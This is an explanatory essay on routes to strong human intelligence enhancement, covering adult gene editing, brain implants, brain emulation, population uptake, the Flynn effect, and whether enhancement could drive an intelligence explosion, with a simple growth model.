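Adults carry the same genetic variants that polygenic scores use to predict intelligence. GeneSmith and kman (2023), in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, proposed changing those variants in living brains. The two writers, who publish under pseudonyms, described a procedure along these lines:

1. Choose variants whose replacement should raise intelligence.
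2. Pack the instructions for a gene editor into tiny bubbles of fat, called lipid nanoparticles, together with guide molecules that direct the editor to the chosen variants. Some COVID-19 vaccines use the same kind of particle.
3. Inject the particles into the bloodstream, with a molecule on their surface that helps them to cross from the blood into the brain.
4. Let the brain cells make the editor, which then changes the DNA.
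5. Repeat with new guides until the cells have received hundreds or thousands of edits.

Even with the newer, less damaging editors, they expected an edit to achieve much less in an adult than in an embryo. They assumed that half of the edits would succeed in an average cell, that a successful edit would have half its usual effect, that the editors could reach 90% of the variants, that 98% of variants would be safe to target, and that accidental damage would cancel 5% of the benefit. Together these give

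0.50 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21

so a set of edits worth 30 IQ points in an embryo would be worth about 6 in an adult. They thought that better data could raise the figure greatly. If researchers built a score from 3 million people's DNA and test results, instead of about 135,000, they estimated that 2,500 edits might add more than 100 points. Like the largest predictions for embryos, that one assumes that the effects keep adding up.

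Delivering gene editors to the brain is the most immediate obstacle. The liver removes most lipid nanoparticles from the blood, so few reach other organs. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used such particles to correct a single mutation in the liver of a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare metabolic disease. Enhancement would require hundreds of different edits in a large share of the brain's cells. Viruses can also carry editors into cells, but the immune system learns to recognise them, which makes repeated doses difficult. A laboratory manager who works on cell therapies for cancer commented under *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing* that choosing and making the edits was relatively easy, but delivering editors inside the body at scale was hard.

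Making that many edits in one cell would be new. GeneSmith and kman found no case of more than 31 simultaneous edits to different places in human cells with one type of editor, or more than 3 with another, and those were in a cell line that is unusually easy to edit. Each edit also risks damaging DNA elsewhere, and nobody can discard badly edited cells from a brain as a laboratory could from a culture. Different neurons would also end up with different sets of edits. The proposal's reassurance is that an average neuron has gathered about 1,500 random mutations by age 45 and usually still works, but deliberate edits would fall in or near parts of the genome that matter more.

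Many variants could affect intelligence by shaping the brain as it grows, and better technology may not remove this obstacle to editing adults. The gene DCX, for example, is active in immature neurons, and its activity falls about eightyfold between the middle of pregnancy and the age of 27. Changing how an adult's cells regulate it would probably do little. GeneSmith and kman point out that about 84% of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain. But a gene can remain active after the period when it most affects intelligence, and all the studies behind polygenic scores compare people who have differed since conception. The assumption that adult edits keep half of their effect is therefore a guess, and testing it would require experiments on adult animals.

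Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic ceiling for adult gene editing at around 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would count as strong enhancement, but the ceiling is a guess, and he gives no calculation for it. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), he still treated delivery as unsolved and doubted that edits could have large effects after the brain had developed.

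### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns signals from the brain into commands for a machine, or sends signals into the brain. The most precise kind uses electrodes placed in or on the brain. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex still fire, and researchers train software to match the firing patterns to the intended movements.

Electrode counts have risen slowly. In 2004 surgeons implanted an array with 96 working electrodes in Matthew Nagle, the first person in the BrainGate trial. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, put 1,024 electrodes into its first volunteer, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024, but many of the threads carrying them soon slipped out of place. That year, surgeons also temporarily laid 4,096 electrodes made by Precision Neuroscience on the surface of a patient's brain.

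The number of electrodes matters less to a user than how much information gets through. For choosing targets on a screen, researchers often calculate

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) / seconds

where N is the number of possible targets. On a grid of 900 squares, a correct selection carries about 9.8 bits. Neuralink reported that Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second, which on such a grid would be about 49 correct selections a minute with no mistakes.

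Implants that decode attempted speech have achieved similar rates. In 2023 a Stanford team enabled a woman with motor neurone disease to produce 62 words a minute, though the software got about a quarter of them wrong. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 62 words a minute is about 5 bits per second before allowing for errors. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to decode a man's speech with 97.5% accuracy at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation.

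More people now have implants, and more money is going into the field. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. In the same month Merge Labs, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, announced about $250 million in funding. Merge aims to connect people more closely with AI and plans to use ultrasound and engineered molecules instead of electrodes. This might avoid the damage that electrodes cause, but the funding doesn't show that the approach works.

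These results matter a great deal to people who cannot move or speak, but they are not evidence of better reasoning. The person had already formed the intention or the sentence, and the implant transmitted it. A perfect speech implant would let its user communicate as fast as someone who can talk. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech argued in 2024 that even healthy people would gain little from a faster connection. They estimated that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, runs at about 10 bits per second, and concluded that the brain sets this limit, not the hands or mouth. Their estimate covers what people do, not everything that goes on inside the brain.

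An implant would have to take part in reasoning to improve it. Researchers can already send the brain simple signals that produce sensations of touch or flashes of light, and stimulating deeper areas can alter mood and desire. But Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help neurons solve a hard problem. He thinks it is more promising to connect parts of the brain to one another and let the neurons learn to use the new links. He points out that white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Evolution seems to have favored long-distance communication despite the space it takes up, so adding more connections might help.

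He guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million connections, whereas current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Between Nagle's implant and Arbaugh's, electrode counts doubled on average about every six years. At that rate, a permanent implant would reach a million in about sixty years, though heavy investment could shorten that. But current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, so adding hundreds of times as many would be unsafe without a gentler design. Electrodes also don't reproduce the two-way signalling between connected neurons, which may be important for learning.

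Linking two people's brains might need about a hundred times fewer connections, which would put it nearly within reach of present hardware. The link could be faster than speech and might convey thoughts hard to put into words. But two people who communicate better are not equivalent to one person with twice as much brain, and Benson-Tilsen isn't sure they could solve different kinds of problems.

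He also considers growing more than 100 million neurons in the laboratory and transplanting them into the brain. In 2022 Stanford researchers showed that human brain tissue transplanted into newborn rats could grow and connect with the rats' circuits. Transplanted tissue would have much more difficulty growing and connecting in an adult human brain, and extra neurons might not help if the real limit is communication between distant regions.

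### Whole brain emulation

In whole brain emulation, scientists would scan a person's brain in enough detail to capture how its neurons connect and behave, then run a working model of it on a computer. If the model thought as the person did, the scientists could speed it up, copy it, inspect its workings, try out improvements and make it larger than a skull would allow.

The scan alone is far beyond present methods. In 2024 a large collaboration published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map alone also isn't enough to recreate a mind. Scientists have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does.

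One reason is that neurons change over time. According to Benson-Tilsen, scientists have some understanding of what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about the processes that take more than about five seconds, which thinking also requires. An emulation without these slower processes might respond plausibly for a moment but be unable to learn or follow a long argument. Emulation is the most speculative of these routes because it would have to get everything essential right before it worked at all, while the other adult methods start with a working brain. Commenters on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* disagreed about how distant it is. One cited a prediction market that gave it a 48% chance by 2039, and another replied that such markets are weak evidence about events more than a year away, because traders prefer bets that pay out soon.

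Benson-Tilsen also thinks brain emulation is the most dangerous route. A partly successful emulation might reveal enough about the brain to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Even a successful emulation might not share the values of the person it came from. The structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people care about, and their varied cells would be harder to model accurately than those of the cortex. If engineers filled the gaps with whatever made the emulation perform well, they could produce a capable mind that wanted different things from the original person.

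## How fast enhancement could reach a whole population

An enhancement method makes little difference to society until many people have used it. Development time is the period until the method works, and uptake time is the further period until many people have used it. Methods that act on embryos also involve growing-up time, the period until the children are adults who affect the world.

The length of the three periods depends on the method. Embryo selection is already on sale, so its development time is over, but its uptake has barely begun and the first children born through it are still at primary school. Gene editing for adult brains would involve almost no growing-up time, but nobody knows how long it would take to develop. Chromosome selection and heritable editing would go through all three periods.

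The time it takes to grow up is the easiest to estimate. One commenter on *New cause area*, an online essay in favour of research on human intelligence amplification, estimates that an enhanced newborn would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. The most important work may take longer. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2010 that Nobel laureates and great inventors of the twentieth century mostly made their breakthroughs in their thirties and forties.

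### If every child were enhanced from 2027

A germline method would spread fastest if every child born from now on were enhanced. United Nations projections show how long the population would take to change even then.

Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which reproduces UN figures, projects about 133 million births in 2027, and its figures for 2027 to 2046 add up to 2.69 billion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) projects a population of 9.51 billion at the start of 2047. If every child born in those twenty years were enhanced and none died, 28% of humanity would be enhanced by then. About 95% of the people born in the twenty years to 2024 were still alive that year, and a similar survival rate would lower the share to 27%.

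The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) counts ages 20 to 64 as the working ages. At the start of 2047, the oldest enhanced people would be just under 20, so none of the workforce would be enhanced. By 2067, everyone aged 20 to 39 would be enhanced. The rest of the workforce would be people born between 2002 and 2026. About 3.29 billion of them are alive now, based on the age groups in Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, which come from the same UN projections.

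| Start of year | Years since the first enhanced births | Enhanced share of humanity | Enhanced share of people aged 20 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2047 | 20 | 27% | 0% |
| 2057 | 30 | 38% | 23% |
| 2067 | 40 | about half | 45% |

The workforce figures leave out deaths. Including them would raise the enhanced share by about one percentage point, because more of the older, unenhanced group would have died. The last unenhanced workers would turn 65 at the end of 2091.

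Fewer births would slow the change further, because a smaller generation of children would take longer to outnumber older people. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute expect world population to peak at around 9 billion in about 2056, according to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

No method would reach every birth in the first year it was available. If enhanced children made up 2.6% of births each year, the share of American babies born through IVF in 2023, they would be about 1.2% of the workforce after 40 years.

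### IVF as a limit on uptake

Every germline method sold or seriously proposed so far needs IVF or something like it. IVF is safe and effective, and it lets people have children who would otherwise not exist. Yet in 2023, more than four decades after the first IVF baby was born in 1978, it accounted for about 2.6% of American births, according to ASRM's *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025). US clinics reported 100,158 IVF babies for 2024, the first total above 100,000, according to ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026).

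IVF accounts for a larger share of births in some other countries than in the United States. *IVF and Global Birth Rates* puts the share at nearly one in eight in Japan and close to one in twelve in Denmark, and attributes most of the gap to public funding. Within the United States, USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?* reports 6.2% in Massachusetts and 7.3% in Washington, DC. Money and policy could therefore raise the American share several times over, but even in Japan, more than seven in eight births don't involve IVF.

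IVF is also hard on the people who go through it. American clinics carried out 449,772 cycles in 2024, and fewer than a quarter ended in a live birth, although some were only meant to freeze eggs or embryos. A fertile couple would have to accept injections, egg collection and a fair chance of failure to gain a few IQ points for their child.

Embryo selection is also expensive. Sam Trejo, a Princeton sociologist who wants tighter regulation, writes in Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that an American IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars and that testing the embryos adds thousands more. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts a full cycle with sequencing and selection at $50,000 to $200,000, and reports an estimate that only hundreds of children worldwide had been born after such screening by 2025. At $50,000 a birth, providing it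 for all the world's babies would cost about $6.6 trillion a year, or around 6% of world output. Prices would fall with scale, and laboratory-made eggs, if they became reliable, would spare women the injections and surgery.

### What the law allows

The laws on selecting embryos and on editing them differ, and editing faces much the stricter rules.

The United States has no federal law against choosing an embryo by its predicted IQ, which Trejo thinks is why the leading companies are based there. Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic selection, though he notes that loopholes exist. In December 2025, the Guardian reported that British couples had used one. They asked their clinics for their embryos' raw DNA data, which they have a right to under data-protection law, and sent it to an American company for ranking. City News Service reports that China limits embryo testing to medical purposes,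 such as detecting severe inherited diseases and chromosome abnormalities, so companies there cannot legally rank embryos by intelligence.

In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 106 countries on heritable editing. They found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has banned it indirectly since 2015 through a budget condition that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to try it. British law allows licensed research on edited embryos for up to 14 days but not their use in a pregnancy. German law punishes altering the human germline with up to five years in prison. After the He Jiankui case, China amended its criminal code in 2021 to allow up to seven years in prison for implanting an edited embryo.

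These laws slow uptake but do not stop it, because couples can travel abroad for treatment and a method can start spreading once one large country permits it. Bans also slow development, because a company that cannot sell a treatment has little reason to pay for the trials needed to show that it is safe.

### How many people say they would use it

Support for polygenic screening depends heavily on its purpose. Rémy Furrer and colleagues surveyed 1,435 American adults for a study published in 2024. Around three-quarters approved of screening for physical health conditions, but only 36% approved of screening for behavioural traits, including intelligence.

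Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) had about 6,800 Americans imagine that they were already having IVF and could add a free service that would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. When the service was embryo screening, 38% said they were more likely than not to use it, compared with 28% for gene editing and 68% for a course to prepare the child for the college entrance test. Since all three offered the same benefit, the 30-point gap between the course and screening reflects reluctance about screening itself.

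The scenario removed the two largest obstacles, the price and the decision to use IVF. The 38% is best read as a share of IVF patients. If 38% of American IVF births involved selection for intelligence, those births would be about 1% of all American births.

Opinion also differs between countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 20 of them in 2019 and 2020, a median of 14% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent, compared with 64% in India. India is expected to have almost 23 million births in 2026, more than a sixth of the world's total, according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*. Few Indian parents could afford IVF at American prices, but the survey results are a reason to think the reluctance of rich countries may not hold everywhere.

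Adults are no more eager to enhance themselves. In a 2021 Pew survey, 20% of Americans said they would want a brain implant that improved their thinking, and 78% said they would not.

### Why 1% of births could still matter

Slow uptake would matter less if a singularity depended on a few exceptional people, because modestly enhancing part of a population can greatly increase the number of people with exceptional ability.

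An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean, and 0.13% of people exceed it. If everyone gained 15 points, 145 would be two standard deviations above the new mean, and 2.3% of people would exceed it, about 17 times as many.

Now suppose that only 1% of births gain 15 points and the rest gain nothing. The share above 145 becomes

0.99 × 0.135% + 0.01 × 2.275% = 0.156%

which is about 16% more than before. The population's average has risen by only 0.15 points. Had everyone received an equal part of that gain, the number above 145 would have grown by about 3%.

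The effect is larger at higher scores. With the same 1% of births enhanced, the number of people above 160 would grow by about 42%. The effect also depends on which children are enhanced. Current customers are mostly wealthy and highly educated, so their children would probably score above average anyway. If those children would have averaged 115 without enhancement and 130 with it, the number of people above 145 would roughly double.

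Choosing among five embryos is expected to add only 5 points. If every American IVF birth involved such selection, the number of people scoring above 145 would rise by about 5%, or around 240 people in each year's births. All these figures assume that scores follow the bell curve closely at the top, where there are too few people to check this well.

People disagree about whether a few more exceptional people would matter as much as the arithmetic suggests. *New cause area* argues that humanity is short of good ideas, including for curing diseases, and needs many more very intelligent people to come up with them. A commenter replies that the world may have a greater shortage of people who can put existing ideas into practice, in which case raising average intelligence everywhere would do more good. The essay's author thinks both are in short supply. If the commenter is right, the main constraint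 is how long widespread uptake takes, because enhancing 1% of births would barely raise the average.

### The Flynn effect

Whole populations have already made large gains on intelligence tests without any genetic selection. Researchers call the rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* reports that two large meta-analyses put the rise at about 3 IQ points a decade over the past century. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cites gains of 7 or 8 points a decade in some countries.

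The rise has since stopped or reversed in several places, including seven European countries. In the most informative study of the reversal, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) used the test results of more than 700,000 Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, nearly all of whom the army had tested at about the age of 18. Average scores rose by nearly 3 points up to the men born in 1975, then fell by about as much. They also compared brothers, who share parents and most of their upbringing. Younger brothers tended to score higher than older ones among those born before 1975 and lower among those born later, by enough to account for the whole trend.

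This rules out immigration and higher birth rates among less intelligent parents as causes of the fall in scores, since neither would make one brother score lower than another. The cause must have been something in the environment that changed between the brothers' childhoods. American evidence is less clear. *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* cites several analyses in which the rise came mainly from differences between families.

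The tests may also no longer measure the same thing. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites work on the Norwegian decline that points to outdated vocabulary questions and to young people's habit of using machines for arithmetic. A man can lose a point for not knowing an old-fashioned word without being any worse at reasoning.

### Iodine, lead and schooling

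Researchers have traced some large gains to particular causes.

A shortage of iodine in pregnancy and early childhood harms the developing brain. American companies began selling iodised salt in 1924, and it spread across the country within a few years. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil (2017) compared people born just before and just after that date, in areas naturally poor or rich in iodine. They had no individual IQ scores, so they used Second World War records of which recruits joined the Army Air Forces, where those with high test scores were more likely to be sent. Among recruits born after iodisation, those from iodine-poor areas caught up with the rest. Feyrer and colleagues estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population, and that it accounted for roughly a decade's worth of the American Flynn effect. The sudden change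 also caused a sharp rise in deaths from thyroid disease among older people in the deficient areas.

Lead damages children's brains even at low doses. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies of 1,333 children in 2005 and found that IQ was about 7 points lower at a blood lead level of 30 micrograms per decilitre than at 2.4. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) combined estimates of this kind with records of blood lead and petrol use, and calculated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans born in the late 1960s, when exposure was highest, by nearly 6 points on average. Later generations avoided most of that loss because governments took lead out of petrol. The estimate comes from a model, and poor children were exposed to more lead, so other hardships could explain some of the apparent damage.

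A 2018 meta-analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of schooling adds 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the kind of study. Studies that followed people over time and adjusted for their earlier test scores found a gain of about 1 point. Studies of laws that made children stay at school longer found about 2. Studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school found about 5, but they tested children who were still at school, and some of that gain may have been temporary. The studies of school-leaving laws are the best guide to a change across a whole population, because the pupils did not choose to stay on.

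Iodised salt came into use very quickly. It cost almost nothing, required no clinic, and reached people who had not decided to enhance their children. No germline method has any of these advantages.

### Why these gains brought no singularity

A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 30 points over a century, the lower end of strong enhancement. The average person today would score about 130 on the norms of a century ago. If that were a real gain in ability, and equal at every level, about 16% of people would now exceed 145 on the old norms, more than a hundred times the original share. Science and technology advanced enormously over that century, and better-educated populations surely contributed, but nobody has observed a hundredfold increase in people that able, or an intelligence explosion.

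This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a higher average IQ would be enough to set off a singularity. The usual reply is that the gains went mostly to the wrong people for that purpose. Iodine, for example, helped people who had been deficient in it. The Nordic review supports this reply more generally, reporting that Danish gains from the 1950s to the 1980s came particularly from the lower end of the range. Correcting a deficiency also works only once. Another commenter on *New cause area* claims that reducing lead exposure can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. The author welcomes this but points out that the same lead can be removed from the environment only once.

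However, some evidence shows that top scores also rose, at least in the United States. Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz (2011) examined about 1.7 million test results from academically gifted American children, collected over about thirty years, and found that the top 5% had gained at about the same rate as everyone else, mostly in mathematics.

People may have improved at the tests more than they improved at thinking. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reanalysed five sets of data in 2004 and found that a rise in the general abilities behind the scores could not fully explain the gains, because people improved far more on some kinds of question than on others. Longer schooling and more practice with abstract puzzles would produce that pattern.

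Both replies preserve the case for strong enhancement, but they require a method to raise the ability to solve new problems in people who are already healthy, well fed and well taught. Adding iodine and removing lead succeeded without having to do this, so their success is poor evidence that a germline method could.

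## Whether enhancement would feed on itself

An intelligence explosion requires each round of enhancement to lead to another at least as large. Iodised salt raised intelligence across whole populations, but the people who benefited did not go on to develop a stronger enhancement.

### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated I. J. Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines as a set of premises, so that critics would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

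1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, reluctance or a ban. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Even if his argument is sound, it does not imply a singularity in the next twenty years.

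Human-level intelligence already exists in people, so a version of the argument about enhancement can start at premise 2. Chalmers supports that premise with the idea of an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because programmers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because making an already accurate copy more accurate only reproduces the same mind. To produce greater intelligence, emulation would have to lead to another method, such as redesigning the copied brain.

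Premise 3 applies the same step to each new system. A system more intelligent than its creator should be better at designing intelligent systems, so it can create a successor that improves on it by at least as much as it improved on its creator. This depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if returns diminished, for instance if a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next system, then 2.5%, and so on.

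Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing comparable. But Alonzo Church reached Turing's main mathematical result independently in 1936, and Konrad Zuse had built a programmable computer by 1941, so without Turing, computers would probably have arrived somewhat later. Turing's case shows that exceptional people matter, but not that the returns to intelligence are proportional.

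Chalmers accepts that enhanced people might discover further enhancements. He expects biology to limit how fast brains can work, and perhaps how well, so he considers enhancement with a biological core "at best a first stage" of an intelligence explosion.

### Which human methods could be extended

The methods covered so far differ in how far people could extend them and how long each round would take. The times in the table are rough, and those for methods that do not yet exist are guesses.

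| Method | What later rounds could improve | Main limit | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Polygenic scores, number of embryos | About 9 points from ten embryos, using common variants | 20–25 years |
| Repeated selection or embryo editing | Number of rounds or edits | Predictions untested far beyond the present range | 20–25 years |
| Stimulants | Dose, choice of drug | Performance falls beyond a peak | Weeks |
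| Editing adult neurons | Number of edits | Delivery to the brain, and genes that act only during growth | Years |
| Implants | Number of connections | Damage to neurons, and no known way to assist reasoning | Years |
| Brain emulation | Speed, size, design | Nobody can make one | Possibly days |

Embryo selection fails Chalmers's test because its gains level off. Repeated selection and embryo editing come closer, but researchers could check the results of each round only once the children had grown up. Unenhanced scientists could improve the technology in the meantime, but enhancement would not have caused that progress.

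Some advocates do not want an open-ended loop. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen aims for many people to have intelligence seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He would stop there because he considers the risks of going further unnecessary, a reluctance that counts as a defeater in Chalmers's terms.

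### Pearce's self-editing humans

David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, gives the fullest account of how enhancement could feed on itself through human biology. He does not expect this to happen through embryos. He thinks the gains from germline engineering would build up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, which he calls "not a BioSingularity".

His faster route is for living people to edit themselves. These biohackers, as he calls them, would simulate changes to their genes, make the promising ones in their own cells, and use their improved minds to plan the next set. They would start with single genes, then move to clusters and then hundreds, along with the controls that switch genes on and off in each part of the brain. They would also grow new neurons and might enlarge their skulls to make room for them. Only a few people would need to understand the details,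 because everyone else could use software with a simple interface. Narrow AI would help design the edits, and smarter people would in turn build better AI.

Pearce dates this only to "later this century". It would therefore be compatible with his forecast if self-enhancement were still decades away.

Pearce also describes a difficulty that would slow the loop. Scientists gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but seemed to become more sensitive to pain. He imagines a person who makes the same change and then adds a variant of another gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. But some SCN9A mutations remove the ability to feel pain, which leaves people prone to serious injury. Each correction can require another, and the number of combinations to check grows very quickly.

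Pearce acknowledges that randomised trials of such changes would take decades, and he doubts that ethics committees would approve most of them. He expects biohackers to go ahead without permission. They would still have to wait to discover harms that take years to appear. They would also learn less from one another's results than doctors would learn from a trial, because each biohacker would have a different genome and a different set of edits. A good enough simulation could replace much of this testing, but it would have to predict how hundreds of genetic changes affect a whole mind, and no existing model comes close to doing this.

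### A model with a delay

A simple growth model shows how much the wait between rounds matters. Let A be the stock of knowledge, L the number of researchers and h their average ability. Then

dA/dt = c × A(t)^φ × L^λ × h(t)^μ

h(t) = A(t − τ)^θ

The left-hand side of the first line is the rate at which researchers produce new knowledge, and c is a constant. The second line makes researchers' ability depend on the knowledge available τ years earlier, when they were enhanced. For germline methods, τ is about 25 years. Ability has to be on a scale where doubling makes sense, such as the rate at which someone solves hard problems. IQ is unsuitable because it ranks people against one another.

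The exponents have the following meanings:

- φ is the return to existing knowledge. If it is 1, doubling what people know doubles the rate of discovery. If it is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder, perhaps because people found the easy ones first.
- λ is the return to the number of researchers. It is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work.
- μ is the return to ability. It is above 1 if making a researcher twice as able more than doubles what that researcher discovers.
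- θ is the return to enhancement technology, meaning how much more able people become as knowledge grows.

Suppose that the number of researchers stays constant. Without a delay, the rate of discovery is proportional to A^(φ + μθ). If φ + μθ is below 1, growth slows down. If it equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, knowledge reaches infinity after a finite time,

T = 1 / [(φ + μθ − 1) × g]

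where g is the initial growth rate. With φ and μθ both equal to 1 and g at 2% a year, T is 50 years. In reality some physical limit would intervene first.

A 25-year delay rules out this result as long as φ is no more than 1. For the next 25 years, the ability of adult researchers depends only on knowledge that already exists, so it is fixed and finite. Knowledge can therefore grow at most exponentially, and it is still finite when the 25 years end. The same reasoning applies to every later 25-year period. If φ were above 1, knowledge would reach infinity even without enhancement.

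Growth can still speed up enormously. The table shows the growth rate of knowledge when φ and μθ both equal 1 and enhancement begins in year 0.

| Year | No delay | 5-year delay | 25-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 2.8% | 2% |
| 50 | infinite | 9% | 3.3% |
| 70 | – | about 300% | 5.4% |
| 100 | – | beyond any realistic limit | 20% |

With the 25-year delay, enhancement has no effect on research for the first two decades, because none of the enhanced children is yet a researcher. At most one germline cycle fits into two decades, so enhancement could feed on itself that quickly only through methods that work on adults or on digital minds. Even those methods might not be enough, because without any delay, φ + μθ would have to be 3.5 for growth starting at 2% to run away within 20 years.

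Digital minds could also shorten the delay between improvements. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which computer designers double their own speed every two years of subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Greater intelligence does not shorten childhood, so four cycles of germline enhancement would still take a century.

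### Ideas that become harder to find

The example in the table assumes that φ is 1, which is generous. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much growth each unit of research effort produces across industries, products and firms. They found that this research productivity was falling sharply almost everywhere, while research effort rose. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

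Chips became roughly a million times denser over about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold increase in research effort kept the growth rate steady. If λ is 1 and researchers' ability did not change, this implies a φ of roughly 0.8. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy as a whole is much less favourable and corresponds to a φ of about −2.1. The loop would produce accelerating growth only if μθ exceeded 0.2 in the first case and 3.1 in the second.

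Enhancement research might resemble either case, but evidence from biology gives some reason for caution. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950.

As ideas have become harder to find, societies have so far avoided stagnation by employing more researchers. Bloom and colleagues calculated that research effort in the United States has to double every 13 years to keep economic growth constant, which is almost a fourfold increase over a 25-year generation. If the number of researchers stopped growing, each enhanced generation would have to be nearly four times as productive as the last to keep progress at its present speed. Enhancement could therefore be very valuable without speeding up progress.

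### How much more an intelligent person discovers

People who expect an explosion tend to believe that small gains in intelligence greatly increase what people can do, which would make μ large. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans have far more than three or four times as much science. He also saw no sign that each further improvement in the human line had required stronger selection than the last, as it would have if returns were diminishing steeply.

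The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008, attributes human success mainly to culture. Once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge built up across whole societies, and no individual had to be clever enough to rediscover it. He thinks later accelerations, such as those that followed farming and industry, came from large numbers of people trading and copying innovations. On this view, A and L account for most progress, and a small group of enhanced people would be unlikely to outpace everyone else.

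Their debate was about AI, but it matters at least as much for enhanced humans, who would join a scientific community that already exists. The comparison with chimpanzees cannot settle it, because humans differ from chimpanzees in both brain size and culture, and a person who grew up alone on an island would not invent much science. The twentieth century gives Hanson's side some support, since average test scores rose by about 30 points while research productivity fell. If the rise in scores was a real gain in ability, it was too small to offset the growing difficulty of research, but if it was mostly practice at tests, we can learn little about μ from it. In either case, a few people far above the present range might still have a large effect.

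### Algernon's law

Even if the returns to intelligence are high, human brains may be hard to improve. Yudkowsky coined "Algernon's law" for the principle that any simple way of making people much more intelligent probably has a drawback, or evolution would already have produced it. More exactly, if evolution could have made a change but did not, the change probably would not have increased our ancestors' reproductive success. The law is named after a laboratory mouse whose surgically increased intelligence fades in a story by Daniel Keyes.

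In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2008) turn the principle into a test. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why people have not already evolved it. They describe three kinds of acceptable answer.

The evolutionary trade-offs that constrained the brain have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A brain that needed more energy could have been fatal when food was scarce, but now it would be a minor burden. The birth canal used to limit the size of a baby's head, but caesarean sections have relaxed that limit.

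Another answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves the most surviving descendants, which is not always what people value. People may value mathematical ability, for example, even if mathematicians have fewer children. Bostrom and Sandberg add that someone who gives this answer should be able to say how the enhancement would have reduced reproduction. If nobody can, the enhancement may have a serious side effect that nobody has noticed.

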